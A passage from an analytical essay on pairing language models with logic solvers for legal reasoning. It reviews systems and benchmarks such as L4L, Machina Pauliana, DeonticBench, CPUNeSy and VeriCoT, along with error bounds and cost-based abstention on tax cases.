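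For vague standards, *Closing the Loop* offers a weaker guarantee. Its example is the US constitutional test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its substantial effect on interstate commerce. The first of the test's five factors is whether the activity is "economic in nature". The model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason. The checker confirms that the model addressed all five factors in the right order, but it cannot determine whether an activity such as growing marijuana for personal use is economic.

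Even the order of the factors involves interpretation. In the proposed encoding, a law that regulates a noneconomic activity fails regardless of the other four factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. The encoding therefore settles a question the Court left open, which is what Diver objects to. Nobody has benchmarked the design against other legal AI, so its practical value is unknown.

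### Opposing sides extract the facts

If law is a contest, as Leith argues, a system could let two sides present the case. Chen, Cai and colleagues built such a system, known as L4L or L4M, for Chinese criminal law (*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, 2025).

Two language models receive the same description of a case. One acts as prosecutor and seeks a conviction, while the other acts as defence lawyer and seeks an acquittal. Each extracts facts and proposes statutes. A neutral model translates both sets into logic, and the Z3 solver checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions of each statute. If statements contradict each other, Z3 identifies a minimal set that cannot all be true, and the model responsible must revise or drop them. After up to three rounds, human lawyers can step in. If they don't, a judge model writes the verdict and sentence from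 the remaining provisions.

In one case, Gong Qiang had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug. The prosecutor model cited the article on repeat offenders, and the defence model cited the one on confessions. Z3 kept both, along with the article on drug trafficking. For such a small quantity, that article allows up to three years in prison, or three to seven if the circumstances are serious. The facts given to Z3 included no serious circumstance, so the lower range applied. The judge model chose two years, and the real court had imposed one year and two months.

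The solver supplied the sentencing range. Language models decided whether the circumstances were serious, a finding that could have more than doubled the maximum sentence, and where in the range the sentence should fall.

Chen and colleagues tested L4L on cases sampled from a collection of 11,200. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the right provisions. F1 combines the share of cited provisions that were correct with the share of correct provisions that the system found, and its maximum is 1. General provisions cover matters such as repeat offending, and specific provisions define the crimes.

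| System | General provisions | Specific provisions | Average sentencing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4L | 0.35 | 0.75 | 17.3 months |
| L4L without the defence model | 0.30 | 0.63 | 20.0 months |
| L4L without Z3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months |
| GPT-4o with retrieved statutes | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 months |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.69 | 16.0 months |

L4L was the best at finding provisions, although about 70% of the general provisions it cited were wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet, without a solver, predicted sentences closer to the real ones. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct statutes, L4L's sentencing error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of any system. They also added facts that should have made new provisions apply to the cases. L4L identified 56.3% of those provisions, but DeepSeek V3 identified 55.9% on its own.

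Adding the defence model seems to have helped. The benefit of Z3 is harder to judge, because L4L without it scores exactly the same as GPT-4o with retrieved statutes. Chen and colleagues may have removed the opposing models along with the solver, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

L4L's design could help with vague terms. If the prosecutor model classifies the circumstances as serious and the defence model does not, their disagreement suggests that the question is open, and the system could report it to a person. Instead, L4L has a model revise or drop whatever causes a contradiction. Chen and colleagues leave open-textured rules to future work, so their results do not answer Leith's argument.

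### A Dutch insolvency claim

The most direct test of the objection comes from the Netherlands. When a company goes bankrupt, an insolvency practitioner takes over its assets and can undo earlier transactions that harmed its creditors. For example, a director might buy the company car months before the bankruptcy and, instead of paying for it, deduct the price from money the company supposedly owes him. He would recover everything he was supposedly owed, while the other creditors would lose an asset.

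Under Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, the practitioner must show that the transaction was a legal act, was voluntary and prejudiced the creditors, and that the debtor knew or ought to have known of the prejudice. If the other party gave something in return, that party must also have known of the prejudice or been in a position to know of it. For certain transactions in the last year before bankruptcy, the law presumes knowledge unless someone rebuts the presumption.

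Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, wrote these rules by hand in Catala with the help of an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. The program combines the conditions and calculates whether the transaction falls within the last year. One language model routine extracts the dates and basic facts. Boven and colleagues openly leave the open-textured conditions to three other model routines, which decide whether the act was voluntary, whether it prejudiced creditors and whether the parties had the required knowledge. These three can consult 846 Dutch judgments.

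The test used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 on ten cases, most of them from a journal of noteworthy decisions. The system reached the court's verdict in six or seven cases, depending on the model and the number of judgments retrieved. Seven out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for the true accuracy. The test did not compare the system with a model that decides the whole case directly, so it cannot show whether the Catala program helped.

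F1 varied widely between the separate conditions. It was between 0.82 and 0.89 for whether an act was voluntary and between 0.75 and 0.86 for prejudice, but only between 0.10 and 0.25 for knowledge. The knowledge routine has to settle eight yes-or-no points per case, and GPT-5.5's scores without retrieval are consistent with about 19 "yes" answers, of which three were right. The answer key seems to contain only five "yes" answers on knowledge, so these scores are rough. Retrieving past judgments made no clear difference to the knowledge scores.

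In one case, JOR 2014/78, all three models found that the debtor's knowledge was unproven when they were given five retrieved judgments, so the program concluded that the transaction stood. The court had treated the knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it. This supports Leith's view of facts, because the answer depended on how the parties had argued and not just on what the debtor knew. That answer was also hard to infer from the description the models received.

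In the same case, Mistral applied the one-year presumption to a transaction from 2005, although the bankruptcy came in 2009. The Catala program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, so separating facts from rules worked where the law was precise.

In another case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same earlier judgment to reach opposite conclusions on prejudice. GPT-5.5 agreed with the court, but Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible. They also note that their sample is biased towards hard cases, because parties settle routine ones without a public record.

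### Which kinds of law survive the objection

The argument is weakest for rates, deadlines and numerical thresholds. Suppose a German one-month deadline starts when a letter arrives on 31 January 2027. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. Two lawyers should always get the same date, although they could still disagree about when the letter arrived. Deadlines matter in practice, and *Closing the Loop* cites a lawyers' insurance fund in Oregon for the figure that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims, though many of these lawyers presumably forgot the deadline rather than miscalculated it.

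A program can still apply eligibility rules when the legislature has defined their terms precisely. It can check whether a tenant is over 62 or already receives a particular disability benefit, but it cannot establish whether an impairment is "substantial". Some statutes combine both kinds of rule. The Dutch one-year presumption replaces a difficult question about knowledge with a date, but anyone who tries to rebut the presumption raises that question again.

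Good faith, reasonableness and proportionality are matters of judgment, so a model cannot extract them as facts. A logic program can make sure that the model considers them, but the program's conclusion is no more reliable than the model's judgment. The tests on tax cases do little to answer this objection, because the statutes in the SARA dataset were edited to remove ambiguity.

Researchers could test whether a disputed term such as "reasonable notice" can serve as a fact by giving several lawyers the same 200 case descriptions, including routine cases that never reached a court. Each lawyer would decide independently whether the notice was reasonable. If the lawyers agreed almost as often as they do on dates, and a model agreed with them equally often, the term could safely be an input to a program. If the lawyers were often split, the system should report the question as open.

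The critics also claim that lawyers cannot decide whether a term applies without considering the consequences. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the same case and varying only the amount at stake, so that half read that Ana stands to lose $90 and half read $9,000. If the second group found 18 days' notice reasonable much more often, the lawyers would be deciding the fact and the outcome together, and a system that extracts the fact first would leave out part of their reasoning.

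## Where errors arise once the program does the reasoning

A solver removes errors of deduction, such as a skipped condition or a slip in a long calculation. But sceptics are partly right to object that separating extraction from reasoning moves errors without removing them. The language model can still get even a clear-cut fact wrong, such as a date or a sum of money, and the solver will then draw a valid conclusion from a false premise. The model also has to translate the case into a formal vocabulary, which it doesn't need to do when it answers directly, and it can make new mistakes there.

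### An upper limit on wrong answers

Call an extraction error harmful if the correct rules would give a different answer on the extracted facts than on the true ones. Call a rule error relevant if, on the extracted facts, the encoded rules give a different answer from the correct rules. A case with neither error gets the right answer, so:

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(harmful extraction error) + P(relevant rule error)

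The limit holds even if one error makes the other more likely. The actual error rate can be lower, because some cases contain both errors and the two occasionally cancel out. The formula assumes that the engine works properly and that nothing garbles its output afterwards. It also counts choosing a wrong query or clause as an extraction error, so both of DACL's mistakes fall in that category.

The solver's reasoning adds nothing to the bound on the error rate, however many steps it takes, but the bound rises with the number of facts the model must extract. If a case needs ten facts, and the model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time and independently of the others, it gets all ten right in about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰). If every extraction error makes the answer wrong and 2% of cases also have a relevant rule error, up to about 20% of answers could be wrong. To get all ten facts right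 in 95% of cases, the model would need about 99.5% accuracy on each.

A case can easily involve more than ten facts. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) prints the Prolog solution to a tax case with 18, including the wages of six farm workers. A model that gets each fact right 98% of the time would get all 18 right only 70% of the time.

These figures depend on two rough assumptions, that errors are independent and that any error makes the conclusion wrong. Errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people will get several facts about them wrong at once. Without independence, 98% accuracy on each of ten facts means that all ten are right in between 80% and 98% of cases, so 82% is close to the worst possible figure. Many errors are also harmless. If the model records a 17-year-old's birth a year too late, he is still young enough to be a dependent.

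### A wrong filing status

The opening example in *DeonticBench* concerns Alice, who was paid $36,266 in 2017. She is married to Bob, who had no income, and she files a separate return. The simplified tax rule gives a standard deduction of $4,400 to a head of household and $3,000 to a married person who files separately. If we ignore exemptions, a program for her taxable income could look like this:

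```
% Facts of the case
income(alice, 2017, 36266).
filing_status(alice, 2017, married_separate).

% Standard deduction
deduction(Person, Year, 3000) :-
    filing_status(Person, Year, married_separate).
deduction(Person, Year, 4400) :-
    filing_status(Person, Year, head_of_household).

taxable_income(Person, Year, Taxable) :-
    income(Person, Year, Income),
    deduction(Person, Year, Deduction),
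    Taxable is Income - Deduction.
```

The program correctly returns $33,266. Suppose the model had instead written `filing_status(alice, 2017, head_of_household).` This is an easy mistake because Alice is the only earner in the family and "head of household" has an everyday meaning as well as a legal one. The engine would then proceed as follows.

1. It finds Alice's income, $36,266.
2. It tries the deduction rule for married people who file separately. No fact matches, so it moves to the rule for heads of household, which succeeds and gives $4,400.
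3. It subtracts the deduction and returns $31,866.

Every step is valid, and the statute does give heads of household $4,400, so a lawyer could check every rule in the program without finding anything wrong. But the result is $1,400 too low. In a full tax program, the filing status also determines which table of tax rates applies, so the same error would affect the bill twice.

A model that answers directly can also misread Alice's status, so an error like this counts against the separated design only if having to choose from a fixed list of terms made it more likely.

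### Facts that the case does not mention

Under negation as failure, a fact the model leaves out counts as false, as in the example of Ana's unpaid rent. A lawyer would often assume the same. In one *DeonticBench* question, Bob is Alice's son and counts as her dependent unless he is married and filed a joint return. The case doesn't mention a joint return, so the reference program assumes there was none, and its answer matches the benchmark's.

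In the case with the farm workers, a fact missing from the text could change the tax. Alice's husband Harold died in 2016, and she can use the tax rates for surviving spouses in 2017 only if she has not remarried. The text doesn't state whether she has, but the reference program contains the fact `not_remarried('Alice',2017)`, so whoever wrote it must have assumed this. A model that extracts only what the text states would leave the fact out. The rule for surviving spouses would then fail, and the engine would try the rule for single people, which succeeds whenever the engine cannot prove that the taxpayer is married, a surviving spouse or a head of household. Unless some other rule makes Alice a head of household, the program would tax her as a single person. However, if the program never mentions `not_remarried` outside the rule that needs it, SWI-Prolog normally stops with an error, which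 is safer than a wrong tax bill. If the program declares that such facts may be absent, as the tenancy program does for unpaid rent, the engine continues without an error.

The way a programmer writes a condition determines who is harmed when a fact is missing. In the opening example, Alice can claim an exemption for her husband only if the program explicitly states that he is nobody else's dependent. If the model omits that fact, she loses the exemption and pays too much. If the rule instead required only that the engine be unable to prove he is a dependent, the same omission would give her the exemption. PROLEG bases its defaults for missing facts on the legal burden of proof. A model that writes new rules for every case may use either form, so two taxpayers with the same gap in their papers could get different bills.

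### Extraction with a correct statute

Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) made an early measurement of this problem in *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction*. They automatically extracted structured facts from SARA's cases and passed them to the hand-written Prolog statutes. SARA's answer key comes from those statutes, so the rules introduce no errors and every wrong answer comes from extraction. The answers were more accurate when the extracted facts were better.

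Newer models extract facts well, but not perfectly. When GPT-5 wrote the facts for SARA's 100 tax calculations, Jurayj and colleagues got 86 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. If each case needed ten facts and errors were independent, this would mean about 98.5% accuracy per fact, close to the 98% used in the calculation above.

### When the model writes the rules too

*DeonticBench* tests the design in which a model writes both the rules and the facts for each case, so both terms of the limit apply. It is named for deontic reasoning, which concerns what rules require, permit or forbid. Its 6,232 tasks comprise 5,314 on state housing law, 376 tax questions from SARA, 300 on airline baggage fees and 242 on immigration appeals.

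Dou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on 251 of the harder questions. Each model answered directly, wrote a Prolog program from the statute alone, and wrote another after seeing worked examples (one or two, according to the project's website).

The table gives the best score any of the eight models achieved with each method, and how many models did better with Prolog than when they answered directly. Scores for tax calculations and airline fees are the percentage of answers within a dollar of the correct one. The other scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

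| Hard questions | Best direct | Best Prolog | Better with Prolog, no examples | Better with Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (35) | 41.2 | 44.4 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Airline fees (80) | 37.8 | 90.8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Tax, yes or no (30) | 70.0 | 52.7 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Housing law (78) | 32.1 | 46.8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

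Prolog's biggest success was on airline fees, where o3 scored 90.8% using Prolog with worked examples and 37.8% without Prolog. Without the examples, its Prolog score was only 18.5%. Every question in that set uses the same baggage policy, so a worked example already contains many of the fee rules, and the model only has to encode the facts and any missing rules. The task is then similar to extracting facts for a program that people have already written.

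On tax calculations, however, examples lowered o3's score from 44.4% to 15.2%, perhaps because each case depends on different parts of the nine tax sections and an example may encode the wrong ones.

Direct answering generally did better than Prolog on the yes-or-no tax questions and the immigration appeals. Housing was the only area where Prolog helped every model with or without examples, although a coin toss would score about 50 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 when it answered the immigration appeals directly, which is far below guessing and too low to reflect legal reasoning alone. The scoring counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so a formatting problem may be responsible.

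The sets are small, and the results for tax calculations do not establish which method is better. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 60% for the best Prolog score and from 26% to 57% for the best direct score. The gap on airline fees is far too large to be due to chance.

The selection of questions also affects the comparison, in both directions. To find hard questions, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs per question. They kept questions on which at least one program failed, and people then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. Choosing questions on which Prolog had failed puts it at a disadvantage. But the benchmark includes a question only if o3 could produce a Prolog program with the correct answer in two attempts. Of the 6,853 questions in the housing source, 5,314 remain. Prolog presumably could not answer many of the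 missing ones, so their removal favours Prolog.

### Why the programs failed

Dou and colleagues compared failed programs with the reference programs and sorted the errors by cause. They used only hard questions on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed at every attempt, three or four per model.

| Questions | Worked examples | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Arithmetic | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
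| Tax calculations | Yes | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Tax calculations | No | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
| Tax, yes or no | Yes | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| Tax, yes or no | No | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Airline fees | Yes | – | – | 100% | – |
| Airline fees | No | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | Yes | 96.8% | – | – | 3.2% |
| Housing law | No | 93.5% | – | – | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | Yes | 42.6% | 11.5% | – | 42.3% |
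| Immigration appeals | No | 77.3% | – | – | 22.7% |

Wrong rules account for over 93% of the housing failures, but the housing questions don't describe a case, so there are no case facts for a model to get wrong. One question is whether Michigan eviction cases are first heard in municipal court, and the model has only the state's statutes to work from. The figure therefore shows that models encode housing statutes badly, but not that facts are easy to extract in housing disputes.

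Tax calculations do include a story, and wrong facts cause the largest share of their failures, at 42% to 52%. The model typically gets the filing status or a dependant wrong. It often chose the right rule but applied it to an incorrect description of the family.

Arithmetic errors can still arise when the solver does the sums, because the model writes the formulas. In one airline case, Linda flies business class on a $186 ticket with four heavy checked bags. Two bags are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200, and extra charges apply for size and weight. The program has to choose the two free bags that make the total as low as possible. The right choice includes her 54-pound bag, which then incurs a charge of only $30 because free bags have a higher weight limit, and the total is $1,166. A program that treats this bag as one of the paid ones would add everything up correctly but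 return $1,236.

Mistakes like this are really errors in the encoded rules. A correct program that people wrote in advance would avoid them, along with the wrong rules and programming bugs. On the tax calculations, it would remove roughly half of these failures and leave those caused by wrong facts. But the model would then have to use the programmers' vocabulary, which could cause new extraction errors.

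The percentages cover only questions that all three models got wrong at every attempt, and a model's occasional errors may have different causes. Some rows also depend on very few questions. With worked examples, o3 answered about 91% of the 80 airline questions correctly, so the percentages for that row can be based on at most about seven questions. The figures for immigration appeals with examples add up to only 96.4%, which leaves a few errors unexplained.

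Training on correct programs helped with some of these errors. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a small open model, on the reference programs and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for printing the right answer. Its score on airline fees with worked examples rose from 15.9% to 60.4%, but its tax calculation score stayed below 10%.

### The same questions without Prolog

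Two months later, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, returned to the hard questions without requiring Prolog. They gave the model a searchable file of the statute and let it run Python for calculations. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, reached 77% on the tax calculations this way, compared with 53% when it received the whole statute in the prompt. GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60%. Smaller open models often did worse with the tools, partly because they ran out of time.

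The best Prolog score on these questions had been 44%, but the comparison doesn't show that Prolog is the weaker method. Qwen3.5-397B was not in the earlier test, and a model that runs Python also leaves its arithmetic to software. Being able to look up a provision again and correct an earlier mistake may be what helped, and a model that writes a single program can't do either.

The June tests also make the April comparison less trustworthy, because the same models scored very differently on the same questions. GPT-5.1's direct score rose from 16% to 54% on the tax calculations and from 28% to 86% on airline fees, while GPT-5.2's direct score on airline fees fell from 30% to 2.5%. If details of the set-up can change a score by 58 points, they could also explain most of the differences between Prolog and direct answering in the April results.

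### Extraction from real case files

All of these tests use short, tidy descriptions. The case text for a SARA tax calculation averages 83 tokens, or about 60 words. The immigration cases are longer, at about 400 tokens, but much of the extraction was done before the test began. Officials had sorted through the evidence and written an analysis. GPT-5 mini then summarized the facts from that analysis, and people revised the summary to remove legal conclusions. Dou and colleagues concede that the boundary between facts and analysis is "not entirely objective".

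A tenant's real file might contain a lease, screenshots of messages, bank statements and two letters that contradict each other. Nobody has yet shown how accurately a model extracts facts from files like this for a legal logic program, and the case for separating extraction from reasoning depends on that accuracy. Good results on a 60-word story don't establish it, because the story's writer has already left out irrelevant details and resolved contradictions.

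A better measurement could use several hundred closed files from a housing advice service. Two lawyers would independently read each file and record every fact that a checked tenancy program needs, or record that the file does not show it. They would also decide each case, and a third lawyer would resolve their disagreements. A model would then extract the same facts from the files, and another copy of the model would decide each case directly.

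The researchers should report accuracy per fact and, more importantly, how often the program gives a different answer with the model's facts than with the lawyers' facts. With 350 files, a result near 82% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. They should count omissions separately from misreadings. If the program made clearly fewer mistakes with the model's facts than the model made when answering directly, separation would have removed errors. If the two error rates were about the same, separation would only have moved the errors, as the sceptics claim.

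## Checking by agreement, refusing to answer, and the cost of error

An extraction error does no harm if the system detects it and passes the case to a person. In its second use, a logic program helps with this by testing an answer that a language model has already produced. If the model's answer is that Ben owes Ana $900, and the program reaches the same sum from the facts in her letter, the system gives her the answer. If the program returns `false`, the system abstains.

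*From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) tested checkers of this kind, mostly on medical claims. One reached an F1 of 0.85 at spotting contradictions that Galitsky had inserted into general-knowledge answers. None scored above 0.39 on vague first-person accounts of illness, which are closer to what a tenant might write.

### Signals for abstaining

A program that fails to run is the simplest signal of an error, but a program with a misread fact usually still runs. Jurayj and colleagues report that when Llama 3.3 wrote its own programs for SARA's 100 tax calculations, 44 ran and 43 of those gave the wrong tax.

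A system can also give the model the same prompt twice and abstain unless both translations lead to the same result. This catches mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

The last signal is disagreement between the program and a direct answer. A model that answers directly may make a mistake in a long calculation, while a model that writes a program may leave out a provision. The two methods are less likely to make the same error, so agreement between them should be stronger evidence. But the system abstains whenever either method fails, even if the other was right.

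### The price of a wrong tax bill

A system that always abstains makes no errors and is useless, so a builder has to weigh wrong answers against abstentions. Jurayj and colleagues did this in dollars. They imagined a firm that files tax returns for a fixed fee and pays for its own mistakes. If *y* is the true tax and *ŷ* is the system's figure, each case costs the firm the following:

| Outcome | Cost |
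|---|---|
| *ŷ* is too high | The overpayment, *ŷ* − *y* |
| *ŷ* is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of *y* | 20% of the shortfall, 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*) |
| The system abstains | $270 |
| *ŷ* is correct, or too low by a smaller amount | $0 |

The 20% is the US penalty for a "substantial understatement" of tax. The $270 is the US tax agency's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. The average cost over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the lowest fee the firm could charge without losing money.

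If a taxpayer owes $20,000 and the system calculates $21,000, the firm pays $1,000. If the system calculates $14,000, the firm pays $1,200 on the $6,000 shortfall. If it calculates $16,000, the firm pays nothing, because the $4,000 shortfall is below the $5,000 threshold. Abstaining costs $270.

This last result shows a weakness in the measure. A system that subtracted $5,000 from every correct tax bill, and reduced bills smaller than that to zero, would have a break-even price of $0 even though almost all its answers were wrong. The formula also ignores interest and the trouble of a tax audit. The $270 figure applies only if the taxpayer can turn to somebody else. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer might lose far more if the system abstained.

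### Results on the 100 tax cases

Jurayj and colleagues compared having the model answer directly, write a full program, or supply only the facts for hand-written rules, with five similar cases as examples. They also tested these methods in pairs, with the system abstaining unless both attempts agreed. The table gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the break-even price.

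| Method | GPT-5 | Price | GPT-4.1 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76 / 24 / 0 | $299.11 | 48 / 52 / 0 | $532.84 |
| Own program | 53 / 13 / 34 | $122.72 | 39 / 31 / 30 | $228.89 |
| Hand-written rules | 86 / 9 / 5 | $15.78 | 87 / 8 / 5 | $247.99 |
| Direct, twice | 73 / 9 / 18 | $218.64 | 42 / 13 / 45 | $196.92 |
| Own program, twice | 31 / 5 / 64 | $180.23 | 26 / 5 / 69 | $186.30 |
| Hand-written rules, twice | 84 / 6 / 10 | $29.28 | 81 / 5 / 14 | $40.08 |
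| Direct and own program | 46 / 6 / 48 | $138.30 | 27 / 6 / 67 | $185.10 |
| Direct and hand-written rules | 71 / 5 / 24 | $64.98 | 47 / 0 / 53 | $143.10 |
| Own program and hand-written rules | 50 / 2 / 48 | $129.60 | 38 / 1 / 61 | $164.70 |

GPT-5's direct answers cost $299 per case, more than the $270 for abstaining every time, because its 24 wrong answers cost an average of about $1,250 each. The programs GPT-5 wrote gave fewer right answers but cost much less. They often failed to run, which counted as abstaining, and an abstention costs less than a typical wrong answer. Among the systems without hand-written rules, the cheapest was OpenAI's o3 writing its own programs, at $47.43 per case, with 75 right answers, 15 wrong answers and 10 abstentions.

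With hand-written rules, GPT-5's price fell to $15.78. The five abstentions account for $13.50 of that, so the nine wrong answers cost $228 in total. Most of those errors must have been trivial or understated the tax by too little to incur a penalty. The price does not include the work of encoding the statutes and translating the example cases. The examples came from the other 99 cases in SARA, but a real taxpayer's case might not resemble any that people had already translated.

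These prices depend mostly on a few large mistakes. GPT-4.1 with hand-written rules got one more case right than GPT-5 and one fewer wrong, yet its price was almost sixteen times as high. A second translation cut GPT-4.1's price from $248 to $40 by removing errors that had cost more than $23,000 in total. For GPT-5, a second translation nearly doubled the price, even though it removed three wrong answers. The formula had assigned no cost to those three, and the remaining six still cost $228. Because the prices depend on so few cases, they are very uncertain. With hand-written rules, the 90% interval is $15.78 ± $10.34 for GPT-5 and $247.99 ± $341.76 for GPT-4.1.

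The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 price to a system that abstains unless two samples agree, but the results table gives that figure for a single sample. The table must be right, because the double-sampled system abstained ten times, which alone adds $27 to the price.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues quote a different row as the result for hand-written rules. For GPT-5, they report 50 right and 2 wrong, which is the score when its own program had to agree with the hand-written one. From this they conclude that Prolog did not increase the number of correct answers. But in the single-sample scores, four of the five models they list got more answers right with hand-written rules than by answering directly. GPT-5 rose from 76 right to 86, GPT-4.1 from 48 to 87, o3 from 56 to 81 and DeepSeek-V3 from 22 to 78. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 to 40.

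Jurayj and colleagues also found that models were moderately more likely to fail on cases with more words. A builder could therefore also use word count to decide when the system should abstain.

### When both attempts share a misreading

If errors were independent between attempts, a model that is wrong 9% of the time would be wrong twice on fewer than 1% of cases (0.09² = 0.8%). GPT-5 with hand-written rules was wrong on nine cases when sampled once and on six when two samples had to agree, so most of its errors were not random.

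A model that mistakes Alice for a head of household, for example, will probably do so again on the next attempt. Both programs will return the same wrong figure, and the system will present it as confirmed. Different models can also make the same misreading. After double sampling, the remaining errors of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 cost $228 in total for each model, which suggests they made the same costly mistakes.

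Suppose a model misreads the same 5% of letters every time and makes a random slip on 10% of the rest. A single attempt will be wrong on about 14.5% of letters. Requiring two attempts to agree reduces this to at most 6%, but more attempts can't bring it below 5%. Agreement also works less well for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, than for tax calculations, where two random slips rarely produce the same sum.

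Agreement between two different methods should be a better check than agreement between two direct answers, and it generally was. GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time when two direct answers agreed and 82% when a direct answer agreed with its own program. For o3, the figures were 71% and 84%. GPT-5 did not benefit, with figures of 89% and 88%, and it abstained on 48 cases when checked against a program, compared with 18 when checked against a second direct answer.

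GPT-4.1 made no errors when its direct answer had to match the result from the hand-written rules, but it abstained on 53 of the 100 cases. Because it answered only 47 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. GPT-5 made five errors under the same check.

### CPUNeSy: matching extractions and checked derivations

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) adds controls on what the model may write into the program. The model may propose only facts from an approved list, which excludes every conclusion that the rules can derive. The system is designed to answer only if two extractions match, the source text supports the facts and a checker can verify each step of the derivation.

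In one example, Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to enter into a service contract within thirty days. At the deadline, Chen refuses without good reason. Both extractions contain the same four facts: the document is a subscription form, it promises a future contract, its parties and subject are clear, and Chen refused to sign the main contract. The program then applies three rules of Chinese contract law.

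1. The first three facts make the form a preliminary contract.
2. Chen's refusal breaches the duty to conclude the main contract.
3. Zhou may therefore claim damages.

The extracted facts record that Chen refused, but not whether Chen had a good reason. If a good reason would excuse the refusal, the model has to check for one before writing the fact. Two matching extractions would not show that it had skipped this step.

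Li and colleagues tested the system on 240 yes-or-no legal questions, comparing the solver's answers from two extractions. With a model they call K3, the system answered 233 questions, all correctly, and abstained on seven. A single extraction with the same solver gave 237 right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention. The second extraction therefore prevented two errors but added six abstentions. Ignoring computing costs, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than three times as much as an abstention.

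The approved list of facts may matter as much as the agreement check. In an earlier run that allowed a broader list, the two attempts agreed on a wrong answer nine times, and some extractions stated the conclusion as a fact. The later run enforced the narrower list only through the prompt. In a separate test, software that enforced the list rejected all 120 conclusions that Li and colleagues had inserted.

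Other models repeated more of their errors across attempts. DeepSeek gave 220 answers that passed the agreement check, and 36 of them were wrong. For Qwen2.5, 27 of 224 were wrong. On ContractNLI, Li and colleagues added a second model call that compared each relevant fact with the contract. For DeepSeek, this removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the agreement check, along with 51 right ones. For Seed, a model from another company, it removed only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 right ones. The model that rechecks a fact can misread the contract in the same way as the model that extracted it.

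### Rules that detect a missing fact

Two extractions will also agree if the user never mentioned an important fact. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by encoding each legal provision as two rules. An applicability rule tests whether the provision covers the situation, and a compliance rule tests whether the provision's conditions hold. If a provision applies but no compliance rule succeeds, the system treats the description of the case as incomplete and asks for more information.

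Their example is Article 10 of the EU directive on data processing by police. The article applies whenever police process sensitive data, such as health records. It allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary, is subject to safeguards, and meets one of three further conditions, for instance that the person has made the data public. If the user describes the data but doesn't say whether the processing is necessary, the applicability rule succeeds and the compliance rule fails. The system then builds a decision tree from the conditions and asks the user about those that the description doesn't meet.

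In Ana's case, paying a deposit would make section 12 apply. If her letter didn't mention whether she had moved out, the program would prompt her for that information, whereas plain Prolog would return `false`.

However, a default rule can defeat this method. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues add one that prohibits processing sensitive data unless Article 10 permits it, so a user who forgets to mention necessity would get the answer "prohibited" instead of a question about it. The system also takes its facts from a form the user fills in, so it has not been tried with facts that a language model extracted.

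### Checking an answer step by step

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks each step of a model's written reasoning, whereas the checks described so far compare final answers or extracted facts.

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it cannot, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. The Z3 solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the system has already accepted.
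3. If there is no contradiction, Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the accepted statements.
4. If it does not follow, a model looks for a premise that would support it, either in the case documents or in common sense. If it finds none, the system marks the step as ungrounded.

Suppose a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father. A model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. The statement about his age doesn't follow from his birth year by logic alone, so the checker adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A user can then see and question that premise.

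Feng and colleagues write that the checker would have found a contradiction if the model had stated that Charlie was at most 15. But the premises set only an upper limit of 18, so he could be 15 or younger. Z3 could show that the step was unsupported, but not that it was false. The checker depends on the right premises, much as a legal program depends on the right facts.

On SARA questions, only 15.2% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every check. Of those, 87.0% were right, compared with 80.0% of all answers. About 79% of the rest were therefore right too, so failing a check was poor evidence of an error. When the model revised its reasoning in response to the checker's reports, the pass rate rose to 25.2% and overall accuracy to 81.4%. A newer model might translate more steps successfully, but the checker would still prove only that the translated steps follow from the premises,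 as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

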